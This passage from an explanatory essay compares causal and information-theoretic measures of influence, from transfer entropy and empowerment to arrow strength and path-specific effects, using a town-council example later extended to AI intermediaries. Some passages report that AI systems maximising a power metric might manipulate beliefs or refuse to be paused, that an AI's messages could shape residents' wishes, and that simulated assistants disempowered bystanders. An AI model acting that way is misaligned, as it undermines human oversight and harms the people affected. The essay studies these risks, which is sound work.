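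T = H(O_{t+1} | O_t) − H(O_{t+1} | O_t, P_t).

Transfer entropy measures how much better one can predict next year's budget from this year's budget and wishes than from this year's budget alone. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a nonlinear version of Granger causality, which economists use to test whether one series helps predict another.

Transfer entropy can be zero when influence is as strong as possible. In an example from Ay and Polani, two series start with different values and copy each other at every step. For instance, a council might fund each year what residents wanted the year before, while residents come to want what the council funded the year before. If residents first want a library while the council funds road repairs, both then alternate between the two. This year's budget is enough to predict next year's, so knowing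 what residents want doesn't improve the prediction, and the transfer entropy is 0. But if someone held past budgets fixed and changed what residents wanted, next year's budget would change, so the information flow is 1 bit. The records would be the same if the council and residents each alternated independently, but the information flow would then be 0.

Transfer entropy can also be high when there is no influence. Suppose the newspaper picks a new favourite at random each year, and residents adopt it from the newspaper at once while the council adopts it from the newspaper a year later. The transfer entropy from residents to budgets is then 2 bits. Transfer entropy removes the part of a series that its own past predicts, but not the effect of an outside source that reaches one series before the other.

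### Channel capacity

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, distinguish factual influence, which depends on how the cause is currently distributed, from potential influence, which does not. In their example, a hypothetical city has few smokers, but smoking there always leads to lung cancer. Smoking therefore has little factual influence on lung cancer but a great deal of potential influence.

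They propose to measure potential influence by channel capacity, the most information that the cause could convey to its effect under any distribution of the cause:

C(P → O) = max over Pr(p) of I(do(P); O).

The maximisation changes how often residents have each wish, but leaves the council's response to each wish as it is. Gao and colleagues argue for it from five conditions:

- The measure is zero exactly when changing the cause makes no difference to the effect's probabilities.
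- A chain of causes is never stronger than any of its links.
- If two causes each act on their own effect without interacting, their strengths add up.
- Only the range of probabilities that the cause can produce for the effect matters, and widening this range never lowers the measure.
- For a given list of outcomes, the measure is highest exactly when the cause can bring about each of them with certainty.

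Capacity meets all five requirements, but a measure that treats all values of the cause as equally likely does not. For example, the council that builds a library if residents want one and otherwise repairs roads scores 0.81 bits on that measure when there are four possible wishes. It would score 1 bit if residents could want only a library or roads, even though residents could bring about exactly the same results. Its capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

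Equal weights can also make a causal chain look stronger than one of its links. If a yes-or-no ballot decides whether the mayor asks this council for a library or for roads, the ballot conveys 1 bit about the budget when yes and no are weighted equally. The mayor's request conveys only 0.81 bits when all four options are weighted equally.

These are good reasons to prefer capacity to equal weights for measuring potential influence. They don't show that potential influence is the right thing to measure, because Gao and colleagues assume that the measure should ignore how often each value of the cause occurs. They also don't prove that capacity is the only measure that meets the paper's conditions.

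### Wishes that nobody has

The difference between flow and capacity is largest when residents rarely change their minds. The first column of figures in this table assumes that residents want a library in 97% of years and each other option in 1%.

| Council's rule | Flow with these wishes | Flow with equally likely wishes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delivers the favourite | 0.24 bits | 2 | 2 |
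| Delivers the favourite with probability 0.7, each other option with probability 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Library if residents want one, otherwise roads | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Never builds a library: delivers any other favourite, but picks one of the other three at random if residents want a library | 0.05 | 1.19 | 1.58 |

The council that never builds a library has the second-highest capacity, although residents nearly always want one. Its capacity is high because it would respond well to wishes that residents hardly ever have. The distribution of wishes that produces the maximum even gives the wish for a library zero probability.

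Information flow, like any measure of specificity based on actual frequencies, falls as residents change their minds less often, even if the council always obeys them. People may change their minds less often because their institutions serve them well, so a drop in information flow doesn't necessarily mean they are losing control.

As with specificity, it helps to count only wishes that residents could plausibly come to have. If these were a library and roads, the obedient council would have a capacity of 1 bit, and the capacity of the council that never builds libraries would fall to 0.47 bits. This seems better than either extreme for detecting a loss of control, though someone must again judge what is plausible.

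Capacity is also harder to estimate, because it depends on how the council would respond to rare wishes. Gao and colleagues developed estimators that give rare cases more weight. They proved that, if no value of the cause is too rare relative to the weight it receives, these estimators converge on the right answer as data accumulate. But reweighting can't show how the council would respond to a wish that residents have never had.

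### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used channel capacity to define an agent's empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes it as the maximal potential causal flow from an agent's actuators to its sensors at a later time. If the agent starts in situation s and takes n actions, its empowerment is

E(s) = max over Pr(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S_{t+n} | s),

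where S_{t+n} is what the agent senses after those actions.

Empowerment can depend on the starting situation. Suppose a council obeys voters in election years, which are half of all years, and picks an option at random in the others. Voters have 2 bits of empowerment in election years and none in other years. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes this state-dependent empowerment from general empowerment, which averages over situations before calculating the capacity and would be 0.45 bits here.

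The result also depends on which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice with a "sensor" that selects what the agent seeks to control. The paper also notes that the definition for one agent doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect each other. Empowerment starts from actions, so it measures what voters could do with their ballots, not whether the ballots express what they want.

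### Whether people can get what they want

Empowerment appeals to designers of AI assistants because an assistant could try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing their goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, which is arguably a key part of power.

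*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a person's empowerment can diverge widely from their ability to reach their goals. In its example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it. Under one AI policy, the person can flip any of seven switches at each step, or none, but can't reach any goal. Eight choices at each of three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps. Including the case where they never reach one, there are 13 possible histories, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, even though it leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

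Heitzig and Potham measure an individual's power by

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where C_g is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Their conditions require ζ to be greater than 1, which favours reliable success, and they suggest 2. If someone can attain any of k goals with certainty, their power is log₂ k bits. Treating the town's public as one person and ignoring delay, the public has 2 bits of power over the obedient council and log₂(4 × 0.7²), or 0.97 bits, over the one that follows it with probability 0.7.

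The council that always delivers the next option on the list has a capacity of 2 bits, but residents who ask for what they want never get it, so their power is as low as possible. If they noticed the pattern, they could ask for the option before the one they want, and their power would be 2 bits. The measure therefore depends on a model of how people would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham regard this as an advantage because the model can account for people's limited rationality.

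The total for a population combines individual scores in a way that favours equality. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, and adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems try to increase a similar total, but warns that they might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused when doing so raises the total.

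Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a figure that operators of an AI system could calculate from its logs. It requires the share of interactions in which people achieve the goal they pursued, p, and the share in which they would succeed by chance, q. If all goals are equally likely, outcomes reveal at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

bits about people's goals. For the council that follows the public with probability 0.7, p is 0.7 and q is 0.25, which gives 0.64 bits, exactly the information flow. But this only measures influence if goals affect outcomes solely through people's actions, as they do in the model behind the formula, and no confounder such as the newspaper is at work.

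### Assistants and bystanders

Several papers replace the maximum in the definition of empowerment with the information that people's actual actions convey about outcomes, because this is easier to calculate. They call it effective empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) relates it to a writing assistant that suggests text the person would gain little empowerment by writing themselves. A language model's uncertainty about the person's next piece of text gives an upper bound on the person's influence. The bound can be far too high, because someone may choose unpredictably between two words when the choice has no effect on what follows.

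In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. They claim that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. The key does give the agent more capacity, but if the agent never tries the door, the key doesn't change the information its actual behaviour conveys. Effective empowerment therefore misses options that people have but don't use, as information flow does.

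Yang and colleagues used effective empowerment to study how helping one person affects others. They generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that could move boxes to clear or block the way. In a quarter of the worlds, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. They trained assistants to help the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment under these assistants with its empowerment under one that acted at random.

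Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred and pursued the user's goal did so in 49% to 96% of worlds. The difference was greatest when the assistant could freeze the bystander (27% compared with 96%). Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

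These percentages come from simulations of agents that don't adapt to being obstructed, so they are weak evidence of how often real assistants would disempower people. But they show that measuring only the user's power can miss a loss to someone else. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. They tested this objective in 106 worlds where assistants that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those worlds and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

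## Cutting a causal arrow

Information flow and channel capacity describe what happens when someone sets residents' wishes. Another approach leaves the wishes alone and cuts the connection through which they reach the council. If the town would make much the same decisions without the connection, the arrow is weak. Janzing and colleagues set out five properties that a measure of arrow strength should have, then built a measure based on this idea.

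### Five postulates

Let X be a cause of Y, such as what the majority wants and what the council does, and let Z stand for Y's other direct causes, such as the governing party. Janzing and colleagues' postulates for the strength of an arrow, or of a set S of arrows, are as follows:

- If Strength(S) = 0, the probabilities must also fit the graph without S. They fit a graph if, for someone who knows a variable's direct causes, only the variable's own effects help to predict it further. The reason is that removing arrows of no strength should make no difference.
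- If the whole graph is X → Y, then Strength(X → Y) = I(X; Y), the mutual information. Nothing else could have produced the dependence between X and Y.
- Strength(X → Y) depends only on Pr(y | x, z) and Pr(x, z). Otherwise, the strength of the link from opinion to policy would depend on how residents came by their opinions.
- Strength(X → Y) ≥ I(X; Y | Z). The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that X provides about Y to someone who already knows Z. Only the arrow can produce this dependence, so the arrow should be at least as strong.
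- If Strength(T) = 0 and S is part of T, then Strength(S) = 0. If removing a whole bundle of arrows makes no difference, removing some of them shouldn't either.

Janzing and colleagues say that the right measure may depend on its purpose, and they don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy these postulates. The postulates exclude measures that work well for other purposes. For example, the average causal effect violates the first postulate when opposite effects cancel out, as in the town with one obedient party and one defiant one.

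With the second postulate, Janzing and colleagues also take a side in the dispute about potential influence. They considered channel capacity but chose mutual information, because it reflects frequent changes in the cause and because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate. Arrow strength, like information flow, is therefore low when residents rarely change their minds.

### Replacing the cause with a random copy

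Janzing and colleagues picture the arrows as wires between devices. Cutting the wire from X to Y leaves an open end at Y, which still needs an input. They feed it an independent copy of X, a random draw that takes each value as often as X does but has no connection to X's actual value or to Z. In the town, this would be like giving the council an opinion poll from a randomly chosen year. The council would respond to that poll as it would to a genuine one, so the chance of outcome y becomes

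Pr_cut(y | z) = Σ_x′ Pr(x′) × Pr(y | x′, z).

The copy is independent of Z because someone who cut the wire could learn from its signal how often X takes each value, but not how X varies with Z. Cutting the wire differs from setting X by intervention because it leaves X's value and its other effects unchanged. For example, residents whose poll never reached the council could still protest.

The last step is to compare the probabilities before and after the cut, using relative entropy:

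D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)].

Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits that someone needs to record outcomes if they expect the probabilities q when the true ones are p. It is zero only if p and q are the same. If a council builds a library in 10% of years and an observer expects 50%, the relative entropy is 0.53 bits. If the council builds one in 50% of years and the observer expects 10%, it is 0.74 bits, so the order of p and q matters.

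The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the old and new joint distributions of all the variables. Cutting the arrow changes only the rule for Y, so everything else cancels out:

Strength(X → Y) = Σ Pr(x, y, z) log₂ [Pr(y | x, z) / Pr_cut(y | z)].

If Y has only one cause in the graph, the arrow's strength is the mutual information between Y and that cause. For the council that follows the public with probability 0.7, the arrow from the public to the council therefore has a strength of 0.64 bits.

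### Redistributing a vaccine

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who ask for it more often because they fear infection more. X is whether a patient decides to get vaccinated, Y is whether the patient becomes infected, and Z is the patient's age. Cutting the arrow from X to Y means distributing the same number of doses at random, regardless of patients' ages and wishes.

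Suppose that half of patients are old, and that 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones choose vaccination. Anyone without the vaccine has a 20% risk of infection. The vaccine halves this risk for old people and removes it for young people. Random distribution would give a dose to half of each age group, with these results:

| Patient | Share of all patients | Risk now | Risk after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
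| Old, wants the vaccine | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Old, doesn't want it | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Young, wants it | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Young, doesn't want it | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The arrow's strength is about 0.05 bits. This number is a relative entropy, which is never negative and measures how much the probabilities change, so it doesn't indicate whether the connection between wishes and vaccination does any good. Here, random distribution would reduce the overall infection rate from 14% to 12.5%, because more doses would go to young people, for whom the vaccine works better.

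The figure is also an average over patients, so it hides the difference between young people who want the vaccine, for whom the change is 0.15 bits, and old people who want it, for whom the change is less than 0.02 bits. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) makes the same criticism of arrow strength for time series, where the measure doesn't show how influence differs from one course of events to another.

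Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019) object in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that arrow strength doesn't answer a clear causal question. But one of their theorems suggests such a question, at least when there are only three variables. The question is how much the chances of each decision in a given year would change if the council responded to a randomly chosen year's opinion instead of the current one, with Z held fixed. Arrow strength is the average of these changes, weighted by how often each combination of X and Z actually occurs.

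### Ignoring an arrow and cutting it

Janzing and colleagues show that arrow strength has two parts:

Strength(X → Y) = I(X; Y | Z) + D(Pr(Y | Z) ‖ Pr_cut(Y | Z)),

where the last term is an average over the values of Z. The conditional mutual information measures the effect of ignoring the arrow. An observer who ignores it knows which party governs and how often that party builds libraries, but doesn't look at what the majority wants. The last term corrects for the difference between ignoring the arrow and cutting it.

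If opinion and party are independent, the correction is zero. The majority's wishes then vary in the same way under each party, so replacing them with a random year's wishes doesn't change how often either party builds a library. If opinion always follows the party, anyone who knows the party already knows what the majority wants, so the conditional mutual information is zero and the arrow's strength equals the correction.

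### When the party also shapes opinion

The measures differ in the town where the Greens build a library exactly when the majority wants one and the Blues build one exactly when it doesn't. Suppose each party governs in half of the years, but the governing party now also influences opinion. When the Blues govern, they close the schools' reading rooms, and the majority wants a library in 90% of those years. When the Greens govern, they keep the reading rooms open, and the majority wants a library in only 10% of those years.

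(This is the exclusive-or from the discussion of information flow, with 1 for a majority that wants a library and 1 for the Blues. Opinion X copies party Z with a 10% error.)

The measures disagree about how strongly the decision Y depends on X:

- The information flow from opinion to the library is still 0, because the parties' opposite responses cancel out when someone sets opinion from outside.
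- The conditional mutual information is 0.47 bits. Each party builds a library in 10% of its years, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty for someone who knows only the party. Knowing what the majority wants removes all of it.
- The arrow's strength is 1 bit. If the council received a random year's opinion, it would build a library in half of years under either party. The actual decision, which is certain given opinion and party, would have a probability of only 1/2, and log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1.

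The disagreement depends on how closely opinion follows the party:

| Measure (bits) | No connection between opinion and party | Opinion follows party in 90% of years | Opinion always follows party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional mutual information | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Correction | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Arrow strength | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the town never builds a library. The Greens never face a majority that wants one, and the Blues always do. Opinion still has a strong influence on the decision, even though the decision never changes, and the arrow is important for explaining why the town has no library. If the council responded to a random year's opinion instead of the current year's, the town would build one every other year on average.

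*Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) calls it contradictory for a variable to have a direct effect but no total effect. It proposes that X directly affects Y only if changing X alters Y's probabilities no matter which other variables, if any, we hold fixed. By that standard, majority opinion would not directly affect the town's library, because changing it alters the probabilities only if we also hold the party fixed. This seems too strict, since a different majority opinion would have reversed every council decision.

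One could instead use information flow with the party held fixed. In the town above, this is 0.47 bits, the same as the conditional mutual information. But suppose opinion influences who wins elections, rather than the party influencing opinion, and the records stay the same. Fixing the party would now break its connection with opinion, and the flow would rise to 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues regard this as a defect, because the council responds to opinion and party in the same way in both cases. Arrow strength is 1 bit either way, as their locality postulate requires. The difference does matter for measuring residents' total influence, however, because in the second case residents also influence who governs.

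### Arrows, routes and bundles

Arrow strength measures single links, and cutting every arrow on a route from wishes to outcomes doesn't measure the strength of the whole route. In an example similar to one from Janzing and colleagues, residents' wishes affect the budget only through councillors. The councillors always know which of four options residents want, but they deliver it with probability 0.3 and each other option with probability 0.233, so only 0.01 bits of information about residents' wishes reach the budget. Cutting both arrows changes the joint distribution by 2.01 bits, because it also removes the councillors' knowledge of those wishes.

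Schamberg and colleagues raise a related problem with the example of a birth control pill. The pill may directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which raises the same risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would have no total effect. But the arrows on both routes, taken together, could not have zero strength, because the fifth postulate would then require the direct arrow to have zero strength too.

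The strengths of several arrows also don't add up to a meaningful total. In the two-party town where opinion follows the party in 90% of years, the arrows to the library from opinion and from party each have a strength of 1 bit, but their combined strength is also 1 bit. Each arrow's strength also exceeds the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the council will build a library, so it can't be a share of that uncertainty. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, accept that arrow strength can't be used to divide up credit in this way. They propose a separate measure, intrinsic contribution, for what a variable adds to the information it inherits from its own causes.

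Conversely, arrows that have no strength individually can be strong as a group. Suppose residents are equally likely to want a library or roads, and three pollsters each report their wish correctly. The council does what at least two pollsters report. Cutting the arrow from any one pollster to the council changes nothing, because the other two still agree. Any two of the arrows together have a strength of 0.42 bits, and all three together have a strength of 1 bit. Someone who tested the arrows separately would correctly conclude that the council could do without any one pollster, but might wrongly infer that it could do without all three.

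The measured strength of several arrows also depends on how one cuts them. Janzing and colleagues feed each cut arrow an independent copy of its source. An earlier measure by Ay and Krakauer kept the copies correlated as the originals were. Under that measure, in the town where opinion always follows the party, the council would receive the opinion and the party from the same random year. It would still never build a library, so the measure would give the pair of arrows a strength of zero, even though the arrow from opinion has a strength of 1 bit when cut alone.

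### Estimating strength by shuffling records

Janzing and colleagues also describe how to estimate arrow strength from data:

1. Fit an equation that gives Y as a function of X, Z and a noise term, and work out the noise in each record.
2. Split the records into two halves and leave one half as it is.
3. In the other half, shuffle the values of X between records. Use the equation to calculate what Y would have been with each shuffled value, keeping the record's own Z and noise.
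4. Put the original X back beside the new Y, and estimate the relative entropy between the two halves.

Shuffling creates a copy of X that keeps its frequencies but loses its connection with everything else. Here are four years from the town where opinion always follows the party:

| Governing party | Does the majority want a library? | Shuffled opinion | Actual decision | Decision with shuffled opinion |
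|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | No | Yes | No library | Library |
| Blues | Yes | No | No library | Library |
| Greens | No | No | No library | No library |
| Blues | Yes | Yes | No library | No library |

The final column requires knowing how the Greens would respond to a majority that wanted a library, and how the Blues would respond to one that didn't. Neither situation occurs, so the records can't show this, and Janzing and colleagues assume that researchers know it. A council that refused to build libraries whatever anyone wanted would produce the same records, but the arrow from opinion would then have a strength of 0 instead of 1 bit.

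Rare combinations are almost as much of a problem. If opinion follows the party in 90% of years, a researcher with 40 years of records can expect only about two in which the Greens faced a majority that wanted a library. With four possible wishes, two parties and two states of the economy, the researcher would have to learn about 16 combinations from the same 40 years. Janzing and colleagues wrote in 2020 that inferring such rules from finite data always requires strong assumptions.

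Janzing and colleagues found significant bias for some arrows in the original paper's simulations, even with simple linear equations and samples of 1,000 and 2,000 observations. In simulated time series, errors were still large with 50,000 time steps when one variable almost completely determined the other. A national government makes far fewer budgets than this. Pooling many towns or states would provide more records, but we would have to assume that their governments respond to opinion in the same way.

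Societies also have unmeasured confounders, which the method assumes don't exist. *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (Chaves, Luft and colleagues, 2014) derives minimum values for arrow strength that hold even with such confounders. In a drug trial, for example, the arrow from taking the drug to the patient's response must be at least as strong as the mutual information between the assigned treatment and the response. This holds if the assignment affects the response only through the drug patients actually take, and shares no hidden causes with the drug taken or the response.

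Canvassers could apply the same idea by promoting libraries in a random half of many towns. If 60% of those towns then funded a library, compared with 40% of the others, the arrow from opinion to policy would have a strength of at least 0.03 bits, assuming the canvassing influenced councils only by changing residents' minds. The true strength could be much greater, because opposite effects can cancel out. For example, each town might be governed half the time by a party that does what the majority wants and half the time by one that does the opposite. Canvassing that changed opinion equally under both parties would then leave the share of towns funding a library the same, so the minimum would be 0 even though policy depended on opinion.

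## Influence that passes through people and influence that passes through AI systems

Arrow strength measures single links, but wishes often reach a decision by several routes, and residents may want to know how much influence they would keep if one of those routes failed. Suppose the town's council starts using an AI system that estimates, from residents' emails and complaints, how much they want to spend on the library. Their wishes can now affect spending in three ways:

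- Residents vote, the winning candidates promise an amount, and officials take the promise into account when they recommend a budget.
- The AI system's estimate goes into the draft budget without any official handling it.
- Officials also read the estimate before they make their recommendation.

In a linear model, each arrow has a coefficient, which is the change that arrow produces in the next variable per one-unit change in the previous one. The coefficients multiply along a route, and the products add up across routes.

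| Route from wishes to spending | Coefficients | Effect of one extra dollar wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Promises, then officials | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | $0.20 |
| AI estimate, then draft budget | 0.9 × 0.5 | $0.45 |
| AI estimate, then officials | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 | $0.09 |
| All routes | | $0.74 |

Of the $0.74 total effect, $0.54 passes through the AI system and $0.29 passes through officials. These amounts add up to more than $0.74 because the last route passes through both, so they aren't separate shares of the total. If the council switched off the AI system and changed nothing else, $0.20 of the effect would remain.

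### Direct and indirect effects

Routes no longer add up so simply when the effect of one depends on another. Suppose the council either builds a library or doesn't, and the AI system now reports whether residents want a library or roads. The chance of a library depends on the report and on what residents actually want, which councillors also learn from elections and officials:

| | Report favours a library | Report favours roads |
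|---|---|---|
| Residents want a library | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Residents want roads | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The report is right nine times in ten, and there is no confounder. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined three quantities for such cases. Here x is the new wish (a library), x* is the old one (roads), and M is the report. M_x is the report the system would produce if residents wanted x. "Direct" means by any route that avoids the report.

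- The controlled direct effect fixes the report at a chosen value m: E(Y | do(x, m)) − E(Y | do(x*, m)). It is 0.3 if the report always favours a library and 0.2 if it always favours roads.
- The natural direct effect leaves the report as it would have been without the change of mind: E(Y with x and M_x*) − E(Y with x*). It is an average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how often each report occurs when residents want roads: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.21.
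- The natural indirect effect changes only the report: E(Y with x* and M_x) − E(Y with x*). The chance of a favourable report rises from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.40.

(Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural direct effect in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that they called it "pure" and that Pearl changed the name.)

The total effect of the change of mind is 0.84 − 0.15 = 0.69, but the two natural effects add up to 0.61. The remaining 0.08 appears only when both routes carry the new wish. In an extreme case, a council might build a library only if residents want one and a perfectly accurate report also favours it. Both natural effects would then be 0, but the total effect would be 1.

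Natural effects help predict what happens when a route stops working. Pearl gives the example of a firm that wants to know what a decision would achieve if its competitor didn't find out. In the town, a change of mind would have an effect of 0.21 if the AI system failed to register it.

### Routes that no experiment can separate

A path-specific effect is the effect of a cause along chosen routes, while every other route behaves as if the cause had not changed. Natural direct and indirect effects are special cases. A town worried about automation would naturally look at one such effect, the influence that passes through the AI system without any official handling it. In the linear model this was $0.45, but in general nobody can calculate it, even with unlimited experiments.

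Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the condition responsible. The effect can't be identified if the graph contains some variable W with all of the following:

- an open route from the cause to W
- an open route from W to the outcome
- a blocked route from W to the outcome

W is called a recanting witness because it must behave as if the cause had one value along the first route to the outcome and another value along the second. If there is no such variable and no hidden confounder, experiments are enough. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the requirement as a rule that each arrow leaving the cause may carry the old value or the new one, but not both.

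In the town, the AI system's report is a recanting witness. The draft budget has to use the report that follows from residents' new wish, while officials act on the report that would have followed from the old one. A small example, adapted from the proof by Avin and colleagues, shows why this matters. Suppose officials simply copy the report, and the council builds a library if either the draft or the officials call for one. There are three equally common kinds of year, which nobody can tell apart, and the council could use either of two AI systems:

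| Kind of year | First system's report if residents want roads | First system's report if they want a library | Second system's report if residents want roads | Second system's report if they want a library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Library | Roads | Roads | Roads |
| B | Roads | Library | Roads | Library |
| C | Roads | Library | Library | Library |

The first system sometimes reports the opposite of what residents want, and the second sometimes gets stuck on one answer. Both are right two years out of three, and every experiment on wishes, reports and officials gives the same results for both. With either system, the chance of a library is 1/3 when residents want roads and 2/3 when they want a library.

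If residents switch from roads to a library while officials still act on the old report, the chance of a library rises from 1/3 to 1 with the first system, because either the draft or the officials call for one in every kind of year. With the second system, it rises only to 2/3. The effect that bypasses officials is therefore 2/3 with the first system and 1/3 with the second. To tell which effect is present, someone would have to know what the system would have reported in the same year under each wish.

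Avin and colleagues use the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also through the antibiotics patients take for it, so researchers can't isolate what the drug would do if antibiotic use stayed as it was without the drug. They can do this for painkiller use, because in the model headaches affect survival only through painkillers. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) confirms that separating such routes still requires stronger assumptions. One such assumption is that the model is linear, which made it possible to calculate the $0.45 earlier.

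Engineers can run an AI system on this year's emails, then run it again with the same random seed on versions that express a different wish. Medicine has no equivalent test, because a patient can't both take and not take a drug. Comparing the two runs would distinguish the two systems in the table, provided the altered emails resemble what residents would have written.

Other researchers have changed the question. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about routes so that future randomised trials could answer them, without combining outcomes from mutually exclusive situations. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) defines effects through interventions on paths, and claims that researchers can identify them even with a recanting witness. Such an effect may be worth knowing, but it differs from the one that Avin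 and colleagues proved unidentifiable.

Schamberg and colleagues also translate Pearl's natural effects into bits. They compare the outcome's probabilities under a particular wish with its probabilities if one route carried a typical wish instead. If residents of the town with the 90%-accurate report want a library half the time, the wish for a library has a total effect of 0.38 bits, a natural direct effect of 0.08 and a natural indirect effect of 0.20. The direct and indirect effects don't sum to the total here either, and since none of these figures can be negative, they don't show whether two routes work against each other.

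### A faithful intermediary

Suppose an AI system always reports correctly which of the four options residents want, and the council always follows the report. If residents change their minds, the budget changes exactly as it would if they told the council themselves, and the residents have 2 bits of control. One view is that this influence is as human as any other, because the system only passes on the residents' choice, much as the postal service delivers ballots without governing the town.

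An example from Schamberg and colleagues supports this view. A message with two equally likely values passes along a chain, and each of the two later links reverses it with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, the middle link has an effect of about 0.004 bits when it relays the message correctly and 5.5 bits when it reverses it. They suggest that it makes little sense to hold a link responsible for the outcome when it merely relays what it received.

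The opposing view is that influence doesn't belong to people if they couldn't restore it once the AI system stopped tracking their wishes. Someone who could intervene to set the report would control the budget completely, however faithful the report has been so far. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case in their paper on intrinsic contributions. The driver who transports a bank's money could steal it, so in one sense the driver has a large influence on the bank's revenue. But an economist explaining the revenue would leave the driver out unless such thefts had a significant probability.

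Residents can't infer from an AI system's past accuracy how likely it is to depart from their wishes, so they have more reason than the economist to care about what the intermediary could do. The same is true of human officials. Residents' ability to correct or replace the intermediary is what matters, and the effect of their wishes on this year's budget doesn't measure that ability.

Two hypothetical towns have AI systems that are faithful to residents' wishes for nine years and then recommend roads regardless of what residents want. In one, residents vote to bring back the old consultations and regain control within a year. In the other, the council has dismissed everyone who knew how to run consultations. The towns' records for the first nine years are identical, and so are the path-specific effects. As before, the outcome variable must include the town's procedure to capture the difference.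 The natural direct effect adds an estimate of how much influence residents would keep in the meantime.

### When the AI system shapes the wishes

AI systems can also affect what people want. Suppose that each year, before residents decide which option they prefer, an AI system sends them all a message promoting one of the four options, chosen at random. The promoted option becomes the town's favourite with probability 0.9, and each of the other three does with probability 1/30. The council always obeys residents.

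Residents always get what they want, and their wishes carry 2 bits about the budget. But someone who knows which option the message promoted can usually predict both. The uncertainty that remains is only

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 3 × (1/30) log₂ (1/30) ≈ 0.137 + 0.491 ≈ 0.63 bits.

So of the 2 bits that preferences carry, about 1.37 come from the AI system's message and 0.63 arise with the public.

Janzing and colleagues call the part that arises at a variable its intrinsic contribution. They explain it with three trains. If train A's delay makes train B late, and this in turn delays train C, then B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only what B adds to the delay it inherited from A. To calculate it, one writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. (For residents, "noise" includes their own experience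 and judgement.) Substituting these equations into each other expresses the outcome in terms of the noise terms alone. The contribution of variable j, for someone who already knows the noise terms in a set T, is

H(O | N_T) − H(O | N_j, N_T).

This corresponds to a gentler intervention than do(P = p), which would set residents' favourite from outside and override the message. Janzing and colleagues leave residents' response to the message unchanged and replace only the residents' noise term with a new random draw.

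*Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* (Runge, 2016) applies a related idea to time series. Its measures take the part of a variable that the system's past doesn't predict and trace its effects along causal pathways. They need no experiments, but Runge acknowledges that they rest on a weaker notion of causation.

### Dividing the credit

The intrinsic contribution depends on the order in which one learns the noise terms. In the town where the Greens obey the majority and the Blues defy it, suppose that each party governs half the time and that, independently, the majority wants a library half the time. Learning the majority's wish first removes no uncertainty about whether the library is built, and then learning the party removes the full one bit. In the reverse order, the majority's wish contributes the full bit.

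Janzing and colleagues address this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members. It averages each variable's contribution over all possible orders of the variables, and here it assigns half a bit each to the majority and the party. Unlike information flows or arrow strengths, the variables' Shapley contributions always add up to the outcome's total uncertainty.

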